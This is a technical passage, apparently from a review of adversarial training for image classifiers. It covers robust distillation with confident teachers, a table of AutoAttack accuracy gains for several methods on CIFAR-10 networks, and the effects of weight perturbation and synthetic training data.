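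Lee and Chung attributed such failures to the teachers' confidence, whereas earlier researchers had blamed the difference in capacity between teacher and student. Capacity doesn't explain the results in the table, where the worst teacher is also the smallest and the much larger WideResNet-70-16 produced a student almost ten points more robust. The two teachers with low transfer rates give nearly certain outputs on images that fool the student, so the student trains on targets close to the plain labels and overfits, much as in standard adversarial training. To test this explanation, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the outputs of the WideResNet-70-16. The more certain the targets became, the more the student's predictions under attack varied with its training data.

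Lee and Chung's distillation method gives less weight to images whose adversarial examples don't transfer to the teacher. It also adds a term for learning from the teacher on clean images, with more weight where transfer is low. They reported that the method consistently improved AutoAttack accuracy over earlier distillation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with no additional computation. The weight measures how useful the teacher's output is for an image, so an image close to the decision boundary doesn't automatically count more.

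### The size of the gains

Three papers report results for both CIFAR-10 networks, and their baselines are close enough to allow a rough comparison of the gains. Standard adversarial training reached 47.9% to 48.0% with the ResNet-18 and 51.9% with the WideResNet-34-10. The table gives the change in AutoAttack accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same method without the addition.

| Method | Compared with | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 | Evaluated by |
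|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWAT | Standard adversarial training | +0.2 | −0.3 | Another team |
| VIR-AT | Standard adversarial training | +0.3 | 0.0 | Its designers |
| SOVR | Standard adversarial training | +1.4 | +1.2 | Its designers |
| Margin-weighted budget | Standard adversarial training | +2.0 | +2.2 | Its designers |
| TSOVR | TRADES | +1.0 | +0.4 | Its designers |
| Margin-weighted budget | TRADES | +1.8 | +1.3 | Its designers |
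| VIR-TRADES | TRADES | +2.7 | +1.5 | Its designers |

Six of the seven methods did relatively better with the smaller network, as one would expect if they made better use of limited capacity. But most of the differences are half a point or less, and the smaller network again has more room to improve. The difference was largest for VIR-TRADES, possibly because TRADES used a constant of 4 for the ResNet-18 and 6 for the WideResNet, which made the increase in the divergence term greater for the smaller network.

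Methods that treat all images alike can have larger effects than methods that favour important ones. Kanai and colleagues also trained the WideResNet-34-10 with adversarial weight perturbation, which shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction before computing each update. Standard adversarial training then reached 55.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.1 points more than without the perturbation, although some other training settings also changed. Adding SOVR raised accuracy to 56.0%.

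With the million synthetic images mentioned earlier, standard adversarial training reached 59.3%, 7.4 points more than the WideResNet-34-10 reached without them. The network trained on the extra data, a WideResNet-28-10, has about 10 million fewer parameters, so its size is unlikely to explain the improvement, but the two experiments also used different training code. With the same images, SOVR reached 60.9% and TRADES without any switching reached 60.1%. On this evidence, the extra images contributed roughly five times as much as the change of loss, and the two gains were largely additive.
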